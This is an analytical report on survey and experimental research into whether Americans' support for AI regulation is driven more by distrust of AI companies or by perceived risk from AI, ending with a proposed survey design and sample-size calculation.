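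The Harris Poll attributes the reversal partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to the administration's support for AI. But most of the reversal may not need either explanation, because the parties' views of business in general changed in the same way. When Trump returned to office, Republicans' average positive rating of Gallup's 25 sectors rose by nine points to 42%, and Democrats' fell by six points to 35%. Gallup observes that people typically rate industries better when their own party holds the White House. The parties' ratings thus shifted by 15 points relative to each other, compared with 11 for OpenAI, though the scales differ. So general distrust of business does seem to matter here, and part of the apparent partisan split over AI companies is probably a split over business under Trump.

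Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows how an unchanged total can hide opposite shifts in the two parties. In both 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

Confidence in government also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Pew Research Center found that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Yet Democrats remained the most supportive of regulation. In a USC survey in October, 86% of Democrats said the government was doing too little about AI. So did 68% of Republicans, even though Republicans viewed the companies more favorably.

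## Which better predicts support for AI regulation, distrust of developers or perceived risk?

Distrust of AI companies and fear of AI might both lead people to want restrictions, so comparing them fairly requires a statistical model that includes both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to analyze a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Perceived risk (how harmful people thought AI might be) predicted support for slowing or banning AI much better than trust in the companies did, though it is harder to say whether it also does more to cause that support.

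Each measure averages the answers to three or four items, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | What the items were about |
|---|---|
| Trust in the industry | Trust in companies; whether the creators of large language models (the AI behind chatbots) put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions |
| Trust in AI products | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI |
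| Perceived risk | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction; whether it may harm the respondent, people in the US or future generations |
| Support for slowing AI | Public campaigns and government regulation to slow its development |
| Support for bans | Bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it and on making AI sentient |

### What the regression found

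A regression estimates how an outcome varies with each of several measures when the others stay the same. A standardized coefficient expresses this relationship in standard deviations, which lets us compare measures that have different scales. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average.

Trust in the industry had a standardized coefficient of −0.27 for support for slowing AI. If two people were alike on everything else in the model, but one trusted the industry 1.8 points more (one standard deviation in this survey), we'd expect that person's support for slowing AI to be 0.4 points lower (0.27 standard deviations).

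Bullock and colleagues ran the regression first without perceived risk and then with it. They also adjusted for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and how often people encountered AI.

| | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the industry | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | Not significant |
| Trust in AI products | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
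| Trust in government on AI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | Left out | 0.49 | Left out | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Once perceived risk is in the model, its coefficient for slowing AI is more than three times the size of the one for trust in the industry, and trust in the industry is no longer significantly linked to bans. Even without perceived risk in the model, the link to bans (−0.11) depends on how trust in government is measured. It was not significant when Bullock and colleagues replaced their three-item measure with a single item.

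This model may be unfair to trust in the industry, because it holds trust in AI products constant and people who trust one tend to trust the other. The published correlations allow a simpler comparison that leaves products out. Trust in the industry had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI, perceived risk had one of 0.60, and the correlation between trust and risk was −0.39. If these are the only two predictors, the coefficient for trust is:

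(−0.41 + 0.60 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.39²) = −0.21

About half of the link between trust and support for slowing AI remains among people who see the same risk. In the same comparison, the link between trust and support for bans shrinks from −0.26 to −0.01.

Perceived risk alone explains 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI, and trust in the industry alone explains 17% (each figure is a squared correlation). Together they explain only 40%, because some of the variation they explain is the same.

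| Share of variation explained | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| By perceived risk only | 23% | 34% |
| By either one | 13% | 7% |
| By trust in the industry only | 4% | 0% |
| Total | 40% | 41% |

Perceived risk is the better predictor, even if we attribute to trust all the variation that both explain. In that case, trust explains 17% of the variation in support for slowing AI, and perceived risk explains another 23%.

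### Why the better predictor may not be the main cause

If people fear AI partly because they distrust the companies building it, holding perceived risk constant leaves out part of the effect of distrust. Comparing smokers only with nonsmokers whose lungs are equally damaged would similarly understate how much smoking shortens lives. The −0.41 would then be a better estimate than the −0.21 of the whole effect of trust on support for slowing AI.

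If people distrust the companies because they fear what the companies are building, −0.21 is the better estimate of trust's effect, and leaving perceived risk out of the model would make distrust look about twice as important as it is. The effect of trust on support for bans would be −0.26 if distrust causes the fear, and almost zero if fear causes the distrust.

The survey measured everything at one time, so its results fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support for regulation mostly by changing perceived risk, but they acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect.

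Still, if these two attitudes were the only things involved, the figures would limit how much distrust could matter. Even the larger estimate for slowing AI, −0.41, is smaller in magnitude than the 0.52 coefficient for perceived risk among people with equal trust. Distrust could be the more important cause only if something outside this simple model, such as a third attitude or a flaw in the questions, were distorting the comparison.

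The sign of a coefficient can depend on what else is in the model, as it does for trust in government. Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government favor regulation. But on the item that asked directly about trust in governments, people with more trust were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), while the same item's coefficient in the regression was positive (0.09).

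The sign changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and their products, and those people see less need to slow AI. More trust in government goes with more support only when we compare people with equal trust in the companies and products. A politician who relied on the summary could therefore miss that, among voters overall, those who trust government more tend to be less supportive of restricting AI.

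### What the questions measured

The measure of trust in the industry includes an item on whether AI's creators can control all future versions, which partly measures a belief about the technology. Someone who thinks advanced AI will eventually escape anyone's control should say the creators can't, even if they consider them honest and careful. This item probably makes distrust of developers look more like perceived risk than it is. It may also make distrust a better predictor of support for slowing AI, because people who think nobody can control AI have a good reason to want it slowed. The item on whether companies put safety over profits is a much cleaner measure of distrust.

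The format of the questions favored perceived risk. All four risk items were statements to agree or disagree with, such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The six items on slowing and banning AI had the same format, and in five of them agreeing meant supporting restrictions. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would therefore strengthen the link between perceived risk and support. It should have had less effect on the items about the industry, which used a slider or a choice between yes, no and not sure.

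The answers show signs of mild acquiescence. People gave an average of 4.90 out of 7 to a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI, and 3.40 to a statement opposing it. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8 rather than 8.3. The excess is small, but it doesn't show how much people differ in their tendency to agree, which is what would distort the correlations.

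The choice of policies may matter more than either problem. All the regulation items were about slowing or banning AI. Those policies suit people who fear the technology better than people who distrust its makers, who might prefer audits, disclosure rules or fines. Perceived risk might therefore have a smaller advantage in predicting support for the independent safety standards Quinnipiac asked about.

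Perceived risk also combines different fears. Average agreement ranged from 3.86 for human extinction to 5.07 for harm to future generations. Similarly, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey, the share of respondents who called AI very or extremely risky for the average American was 14 points lower than the share who called it that risky for society. Distrust of developers could be strongly linked to one of these fears and weakly linked to another, and a single average would hide the difference.

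### Are trust and perceived risk really separate attitudes?

Comparing two predictors makes sense only if they measure different things. Researchers call this discriminant validity, and they usually test it by checking whether the correlation between the two measures is well below 1. But people misread questions, hesitate between a 4 and a 5, or click carelessly. These random errors make the measured correlation weaker than the correlation between the underlying attitudes, so two measures of the same attitude can appear distinct.

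A standard correction divides the published correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.76 for trust in the industry, 0.90 for trust in AI products and 0.88 for perceived risk. For trust in the industry and trust in products, the calculation is:

0.67 / √(0.76 × 0.90) = 0.81

| Pair of measures | Published correlation | Corrected correlation |
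|---|---|---|
| Trust in the industry and trust in AI products | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the industry and perceived risk | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Trust in AI products and perceived risk | −0.43 | −0.48 |

Bullock and colleagues concluded that their three kinds of trust were distinct because no correlation between them reached 0.90. But they applied this limit to the uncorrected correlations. Given the reliability of the two measures, trust in the industry and trust in AI products would correlate at only about 0.83 even if they were the same attitude, so this pair was almost certain to pass the test. The corrected correlation of 0.81 is still below 0.90, but not by much.

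Distrust of developers and perceived risk are clearly different attitudes. Even after the correction, they share only about 23% of their variation (0.48²), so plenty of people must be high on one but not the other. Trust in the companies and trust in their products share about 66%, so asking people whether they "trust AI" will largely identify the same people as asking whether they trust its makers.

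Trust in AI products is closer to trust in companies than to perceived risk, even though trust in products and perceived risk are both beliefs about AI itself. Someone can trust a chatbot to summarize a report and still fear that future AI systems will harm their grandchildren.

Some of the 0.81 may also reflect a general readiness to trust. Trust in governments correlated at 0.68 with trust in the industry before any correction, even though governments are supposed to regulate AI companies and many people see the two as opponents. The survey asked about both with the same question, which probably encouraged similar answers. The correction can't remove this kind of shared error, because it assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

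Trust in the industry is measured less reliably than perceived risk, which puts it at a disadvantage as a predictor. Perceived risk is still the stronger predictor after correcting for this. The corrected correlation with support for slowing AI is −0.54 for trust and 0.73 for perceived risk. For support for bans, the figures are −0.34 and 0.77.

### Distrust of corporations in general

Bullock and colleagues did not measure general distrust of business, which could account for some of the distrust of AI developers in their survey. A British study did measure it, but its outcome was attitude to AI rather than support for regulation.

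Schepman and Rodway (2022) surveyed 300 adults online in July 2021 for *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. Their scale has 12 positive statements about AI, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and eight negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Participants then completed a separate 13-item scale about corporations, which included "Corporations are driven by greed". Because the AI questions came first, the items about corporations can't have influenced the answers about AI.

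People who distrusted corporations had worse opinions of AI. One standard deviation more distrust was associated with attitudes 0.32 standard deviations less favorable on the negative statements and 0.16 less favorable on the positive ones. These figures are adjusted for personality, age, gender, education, computer expertise and trust in other people.

Part of the stronger link may come from the wording of the negative statements. One is "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically", and another is that AI "is used to spy on people". Anyone who thinks corporations are greedy is likely to agree with the first, whatever they think of the technology. The positive statements don't have this problem, so the 0.16 link, though fairly weak, is better evidence that general distrust of business goes with a more negative view of AI itself.

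Schepman and Rodway offer another explanation for the difference, and both could be true. They suggest that people may credit AI's benefits to the individuals who design it but blame its harms on corporations. In support of this, they found that people who trusted others more answered the positive statements more favorably (0.16), but this trust had no significant link to answers to the negative statements.

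Distrust also leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. Adding corporate distrust and trust in other people to the model raised the explained share of variation in negative attitudes from 12% to 22%. The participants were 33 on average and answered more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so the size of the effect may be different today.

*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) presents a ten-item version of the scale, which would fit more easily into a poll than the full version. Schepman and Rodway tested it in 2024 on a representative sample of 500 people in the United Kingdom. The positive and negative items still formed two separate scales, so people's hopes for AI and their fears of it are not just opposite ends of one attitude. Pollsters using either version to study distrust of companies should first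 remove any item about organizations.

### Views of technology in general

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, October 2026) provides the best evidence that people's general outlook on technology matters to their view of AI. The paper analyzes surveys of 40,960 people in 24 countries, with interviews beginning in 2024 or 2025. Flanders and Nungsari used a machine-learning model to predict whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity from their other answers and characteristics.

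The strongest predictor of a favorable view of AI was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors in all 24 countries, at least in some runs of the model. Confidence in business was a weaker predictor.

The model didn't depend heavily on any single answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.769 with the question about science and 0.747 without it, presumably because other answers contain much of the same information. But optimism about science was strongly linked to views of AI in a group of ten countries that includes the United States, Canada, Japan and Sweden. In that group, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good for humanity. There was no clear link in a group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

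Bullock and colleagues did not measure optimism about science. If that optimism makes people both less afraid of AI and less willing to restrict it, then some of the 0.49 and 0.59 for perceived risk reflects it. Some of the coefficient for trust in the industry might too.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) addresses regulation more directly. Its May 2021 survey asked 3,524 American adults whether the government should regulate AI, and measured four broader values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. The full model explained 20% of the variation in support for regulation. It explained only 8% without the values, but 19% without people's expectations that AI would benefit them or society.

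So people's expectations of AI's benefits poorly predicted whether they wanted it regulated. This is consistent with the 2023 result on perceived risk, because someone can expect both large benefits and large dangers. It also shows that liking AI is different from opposing its regulation. Older and more conservative people, for example, were less keen on AI but also less keen on government regulation of it.

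The results can't show how much of the 12-point difference came from distrust of companies. The measure of skepticism about technology combines four statements, including that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives and that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". The first expresses distrust of the firms and the second a belief about technology, but the model uses both to measure a single attitude. The 12 points also include the effect of individualism, which is partly a view about how much governments should do.

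One item in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) has a similar problem. In May 2024, they asked 1,330 American adults whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley should be given the freedom to innovate" while planning intelligently for AI's side effects. People might agree because they trust the companies, like AI or dislike regulation.

The table shows how much other opinions changed with each extra point on a seven-point scale. These coefficients are in scale points, not standard deviations, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier ones.

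| One point more | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with freedom for Silicon Valley | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Optimism about what science can solve | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |

Someone who strongly agreed with giving Silicon Valley its freedom would be about one point less concerned and about 2.3 points more supportive of developing AI than someone who strongly disagreed. The larger effect on support isn't surprising, since letting innovators work freely is close to supporting development.

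Palm and colleagues use people's views on how much freedom developers should have to predict concern, whereas Bullock and colleagues use concern to predict whether people want restrictions. The data fit either order, as they do for trust in industry and willingness to buy GM food.

Distrust of companies may matter more for opinions about who should make the rules. According to Palm and colleagues, David and colleagues found in 2024 that Americans who trusted technology corporations more had a stronger preference for letting companies regulate themselves. Someone who doesn't think AI is especially dangerous could still object to self-regulation, and a survey about slowing or banning AI wouldn't measure that objection.

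## What happens when an experiment changes who builds or uses the AI?

A split-sample experiment could test whether people fear AI because they distrust the companies behind it. It would describe the same AI system to everyone, but tell half of them that Google built it and the other half that a university did. The university group should be less afraid if the fear comes from distrust of companies, but the difference should be small if people fear the technology itself.

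Such a test can mislead. People who distrust Google and universities equally would answer both versions alike, even if distrust caused all their fear of AI. A difference between the versions might also have little to do with AI, because someone who trusts a university more than Google with medical records or exam results will probably trust it more with AI too. To rule that out, the survey would also need versions in which Google and the university do the same job without AI. People may also picture different systems, for example by assuming that Google's uses their personal data.

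The closest experiments mostly change who uses AI or who writes the rules for it, rather than who builds it.

### Who should write the rules

The largest of them is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people online in seven countries in December 2025. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

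- The aim was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

A respondent might therefore have to choose between safety rules written by technology firms and innovation rules written by a government. The aim of the rules mattered most. Across all seven countries, respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if governments rather than firms would write the rules.

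The table shows these two effects by country, in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned toward firms, and "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
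| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 |

The overall pattern does not hold everywhere. In China, who writes the rules mattered far more than the rules' purpose. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to the government. This apparently reflects their answers about the workplace, since they didn't favor firms on policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulators where the state is less able to govern complex technologies.

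Americans preferred governments to firms by less than three points, even though about three-quarters of American adults distrust the leaders of AI companies. The experiment compared firms only with the government, which many Americans also distrust, and low trust in both can produce a small gap. If the alternative had been a panel of independent scientists, Americans might have preferred it to firms by a much wider margin.

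The results also don't show that beliefs about AI matter four times as much as distrust of its developers. Few people oppose safety from harm, and someone might want protection from AI because they think careless companies build it.

Comparing safety proposals with innovation proposals gives a better clue, because people who think technology companies neglect safety should be especially unwilling to let them write safety rules. But the preference for government was only 1.3 points stronger for safety proposals, a difference that could easily be chance. For national rules alone, it was 2.3 points stronger, which was statistically significant but still small.

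People didn't seem to care much who wrote the rules until they had made a few comparisons. The preference for government averaged 2.9 points, but compared with the first topic people saw, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. This implies a preference of only about half a point in the first topic. A proposal's position on the screen mattered more than its author, as people chose the first one in each pair 55.8% of the time. The position was random, so it doesn't distort the other results.

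Forced choices also make the differences look larger than they are. Besides choosing between proposals, respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The published estimates imply an average rating of 4.81 for the most popular combination, international safety rules written by governments, and 4.46 for the least popular, national innovation rules written by firms. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so respondents leaned toward supporting even the least popular combination.

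Employers use the AI in one topic, the police in another and the armed forces in the third. The preference for safety was similar in all three (12.1, 11.8 and 13.7 points), so it doesn't seem to depend on distrust of one particular user. But although the experiment varied the regulator, no proposal identified the developer, so respondents may have assumed that the same few technology companies supply all three users.

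### Does trust in firms predict support for regulation?

Before the conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a regression that held other characteristics constant, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. The gap between people with high and low levels of education was about the same (0.66 points), with the highly educated agreeing more.

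The article reports that trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. The supplementary tables are less clear. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher on support than those with low trust (p ≈ 0.10). In a second model, which predicted whether people agreed at all, high trust was associated with about 30% higher odds of agreement, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02). If distrust of firms made people want regulation, both models should show lower support among people with high trust.

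These results look very different from those of Bullock and colleagues, who found that Americans with less trust in the industry were more likely to want AI slowed down.

| Correlation | Bullock and colleagues, US, 2023 | Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies and perceived risk | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Perceived risk and support for restrictions or regulation | 0.60 (slowing AI) | 0.11 (AI requires regulation) |
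| Trust in companies and support for restrictions or regulation | −0.41 (slowing AI) | 0.04 (AI requires regulation) |

Distrust and perceived risk are related in almost the same way in both surveys, but neither is strongly related to the milder opinion that AI requires regulation. Many people who like a technology still want rules for it, but hardly any of them want to slow it down. A pollster may therefore find that distrust matters for answers about a slowdown but not for answers about "regulation". The countries also differ, so combining the results from seven of them could hide a link that exists in one.

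The simple correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation was also close to zero, so holding perceived risk constant doesn't explain why the regression found no link. The order of the questions is a bigger concern. Respondents rated AI's risks just before the question about whether it requires regulation, but they rated technology companies only after nine comparisons in which those companies might write the rules. The regression was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

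Trust in firms was more closely related to who people wanted as the regulator. People with high trust in technology companies preferred government rules less strongly than those with low trust, but still leaned slightly toward the government. This fits the earlier American finding that people who trust technology corporations are more willing to let them regulate themselves.

### The same AI in different hands

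Changing who uses an AI system can make a large difference to people's attitudes toward it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues gave 4,200 American adults a short description of a law enforcement agency using AI (*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, first published online in October 2023). Each person was randomly assigned to read about either the local sheriff's office or the FBI. People were much more favorable toward the sheriff's use of AI than the FBI's. They were also more willing to pay higher taxes for it and to share personal data to make it more accurate.

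All the versions involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred the sheriff to the FBI without it. The researchers had predicted this result partly because Americans generally like local control of crime fighting, and that preference might be just as strong if the choice were about who gets a new fleet of cars. People may also have imagined that an FBI system would watch the whole country.

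The experiment also varied whether the AI would predict crime among the public or look for misconduct by officers. This made no overall difference, although there was some evidence that Democrats preferred looking for misconduct and Republicans preferred predicting crime. It also varied what people read about whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool properly, which made no difference either.

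That last result is surprising, because anyone who fears that AI will go wrong should worry about an agency that doesn't understand its own system. Schiff and colleagues mention research suggesting that people who can't judge an AI system may rely on their trust in whoever runs it. This is close to Siegrist's idea that trust substitutes for knowledge. Such reliance would explain why the agency's name mattered but its competence did not.

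### The same institution with and without AI

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) used the reverse design, keeping the institution the same and adding AI. Some people rated how much they trusted those in charge of "American companies" to do what is best for society. Others rated those in charge of "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The surveys ran from July 2020 to April 2021, and each had only one question, so earlier questions couldn't affect the answers.

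The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. All four changes were statistically significant.

| Institution | AI not mentioned | Uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Mentioning AI reduced trust in the police twice as much as it reduced trust in companies, and it slightly increased trust in the government. If people simply disliked AI, trust in every institution should have fallen by a similar amount. Collins and Jones suggest that mentioning AI may have helped government agencies because Americans trust the government even less than they trust AI.

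Perhaps people average their opinion of the institution with their opinion of AI. If so, adding AI should lower the ratings of the institutions they trust most and raise the ratings of those they trust least, bringing the ratings closer together. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings did shrink, from 1.48 points to 0.78. The police don't fit this explanation perfectly, since they started only slightly above hospitals but their rating fell more than twice as much. Facial recognition was already controversial by then, and several states had restricted its use, so some people may have had it in mind when they rated the police.

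Companies led government agencies by 0.71 points without AI but by only 0.10 points with it, and that smaller lead could easily be chance. This may help explain why people in the later seven-country experiment cared so little whether companies or governments wrote the rules.

The experiment also gives evidence of cause and effect, which surveys of GM food and AI mostly lack. Mentioning AI made people trust companies less, so attitudes to AI can affect trust in the firms that use it, even if distrust of firms also makes people fear AI.

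But some of the effect on companies was not specific to AI. Trust fell by 0.23 points when the companies used smartphone apps, about half as much as when they used AI. It fell by 0.47 points when they gave workers implicit bias training, slightly more than for AI. Perhaps people become suspicious whenever a question draws attention to what a company is doing, although mindfulness training did not lower trust. The evidence that AI itself reduces trust is clearer for the police, since trust in them fell by only 0.21 points when they used apps.

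Mentioning AI may also have changed which companies people thought of. Someone asked about American companies might picture a local builder or a supermarket, but "companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems" sounds more like Facebook, especially in 2020. People would then give lower ratings even if they had no opinion of AI.

Some questionnaire items were more relevant to who builds AI. They covered research labs and academic teams that develop AI systems, as well as labs and teams in general. The article doesn't report the results for these items, but Collins and Jones have made the data public, so another researcher could compare the penalty for developing AI with the penalty for using it.

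### AI compared with other science

People may trust a company less for adopting AI because they distrust AI more than other new technologies. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested whether people distrust AI more in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In March and April 2024, 1,491 American adults each read three short texts, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. A random half read about advances in AI, and the other half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. All participants then rated how much they trusted each advance they had read about. The last column shows how much lower trust was for AI than for the other advances, in standard deviations.

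| Field | AI text | Other text | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models behind ChatGPT | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, still in preclinical studies | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The role of oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love | 1.22 |

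AI did worse in all three fields, but the gap varied widely. It was smallest in medicine, the field where Annenberg found Americans most hopeful about AI. People therefore don't seem to distrust all uses of AI equally.

The paired texts differ in much more than whether they involve AI. Trusting a chatbot can mean relying on it or confiding in it, which nobody has to do with a finding about how babies learn. The builders also differ, because GPT-4 and Replika are commercial products, while the other texts on language and relationships describe scientific research. Distrust of companies could have contributed to these two gaps, which were the largest. The gap was much smaller in medicine, where both texts describe ways of fighting cancer. We'd expect this if people were reacting to companies, but also if they saw more use in detecting cancer than in having a relationship with a chatbot.

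Fear explained only a little of the distrust. Nikolova and Angrisani asked people whether each text made them afraid or excited, whether they understood the advance, and whether it could benefit humanity. By their estimates, fear accounted for about 16% of the trust gap in language, 10% in relationships and 7% in medicine. In relationships, seeing less benefit in the AI was the biggest factor. These estimates assume that fear reduces trust rather than the reverse. The experiment couldn't test that assumption because it didn't assign fear at random.

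### Who builds the AI

The best-known comparison of AI developers dates from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). Each person rated their confidence in five organizations, chosen at random from a list of 15, to develop AI in the public's best interests. About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%), and 44% had that much in tech companies. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten saying they had no confidence in it. The survey took place soon after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, but a small pilot survey in 2017 had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook.

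Replacing "university researchers" with "tech companies" lowered confidence by only six points, while naming one unpopular company made a much larger difference. When asked about managing AI rather than developing it, people also rated each big company lower than "tech companies" in general. The mix of organizations has changed since the survey, which listed OpenAI as an example of a nonprofit research organization.

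In 2018, Americans had more confidence in tech companies (41%) than in the federal government (26%) to manage AI. By December 2025, they slightly preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms. This may reflect the fall in confidence in large technology companies that Gallup has recorded, but the questions are too different to be sure, since someone can have little confidence in the government and still think that writing rules is its job.

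These ratings are about the organizations, not about AI. Zhang and Dafoe checked whether people with more confidence in companies, governments or international bodies were more supportive of developing AI, and found no link for any of the three. They note that studies of GM food and nanotechnology have found such a link. But their survey took place four years before ChatGPT, when many people may not have connected their opinion of Facebook or the FBI with a technology they rarely thought about.

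People's trust in AI developers also seems to depend on how the developers behave. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, showed participants 40 descriptions of imaginary AI companies and analyzed the answers to the last 27. The companies varied in transparency, openness to customers' feedback, standards, training data and reliability. Transparency and openness to feedback increased trust the most, and following national or international standards also helped. Data quality and reliability mattered less.

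People responded to evidence about a company's conduct, which suggests that distrust of AI developers isn't just a fixed dislike of big companies. The weak effect of data quality may be due to how it was described. The version meant to sound best had the company training its AI on "a limited amount of data" that it had designed for the task, and a nonexpert might well prefer a large amount. More importantly, every description was of a company, and participants judged the company rather than the danger of its AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more transparent company would make people less afraid of AI, or whether they'd trust a university or government agency more.

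None of these studies changed only the developer of an AI system, keeping the system and its use the same, and then asked people how dangerous the system is or how strictly the government should regulate it. Even *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which studied how people choose an AI assistant, didn't vary the provider. It asked people to choose between imaginary subscription plans that differed in price, use of their conversations and sponsored content.

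A planned American experiment comes closer. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a study in which about 5,000 adults would choose between AI assistants with different providers, prices and levels of performance. Half would see only private assistants, and half would also see a public one. The public assistant would be labeled either as provided by a government agency or as sponsored by the agency but powered by Google and OpenAI. Comparing responses to the two labels would show how much people care about who builds an assistant when the government backs it in both cases.

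The fieldwork was due to end in April 2026, but Lee and Yang don't appear to have published results yet. Their results will be about demand for AI assistants rather than fear of AI. People who have never used an assistant and have no interest in one will skip the choices, and they probably include many of the people who fear AI most.

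## What survey design would separate the attitudes?

A survey would separate the attitudes better if it changed both the product and its developer. Changing only the developer of an AI system wouldn't be enough, because people who trust a university more than Google with AI may trust it more with everything.

Suppose a hospital wants a computer system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Each respondent reads one of four descriptions of the system, picked at random. The developer is either a large technology company or a public research institute, and the product is either an AI system or ordinary software that does the same job. Everyone then rates how likely the system is to seriously harm patients.

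The table gives invented results, namely the share of each group who think serious harm is likely.

| Invented figures | Large technology company | Public research institute | Effect of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Ordinary software | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Effect of AI | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points (the interaction) |

### Reading the four percentages

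In the institute's column, switching from software to AI raises the share who expect harm from 40% to 50%. Since no company is involved, this 10-point rise reflects attitudes to AI itself. In the software row, where there is no AI, switching from the institute to the company adds 5 points, which reflect what people think of technology companies whatever they make.

If the two effects added up, 55% would expect harm from a company's AI system (40 + 10 + 5). The invented figure is 60%. The extra 5 points are the interaction, or how much more the company matters for AI than for software (10 − 5). We'd expect this interaction if people distrust companies specifically as developers of AI.

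Averages would not show that the company's effect differs between the two products. On average, the company adds 7.5 points and AI adds 12.5, but those averages would be the same if the company added 7.5 points to both products.

An interaction can also appear without any special distrust of AI developers. People might think that a technology company is equally careless with all its products but that its carelessness does more damage when the product is more dangerous. In the software row, the company raises the share who expect harm from 40% to 45%, an increase of one eighth. The same proportional increase would take 50% to about 56%, which would account for roughly one of the five extra points.

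The design also can't separate distrust of technology companies from distrust of big business, because it only compares a technology company with an institute. Separating them would require a third developer, such as a large maker of medical equipment. The 10 points in the institute's column could include distrust of the institute, if people don't trust anyone to build AI safely, so the survey should also ask how much people trust each developer.

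### Why a poll of 1,000 is too small

The interaction is the hardest of these effects to measure because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a percentage near 50% in a group of n people, it is √(0.25/n). For the interaction, it is √(4 × 0.25/n), or 1/√n.

With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√500 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. A true interaction of 5 points would be barely larger than that, so the survey would have only about a 20% chance of getting a statistically significant result.

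Researchers usually want that chance, called power, to be at least 80%. For this, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error:

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² = 3,136

The survey therefore needs about 3,100 people in each group, or 12,500 in all.

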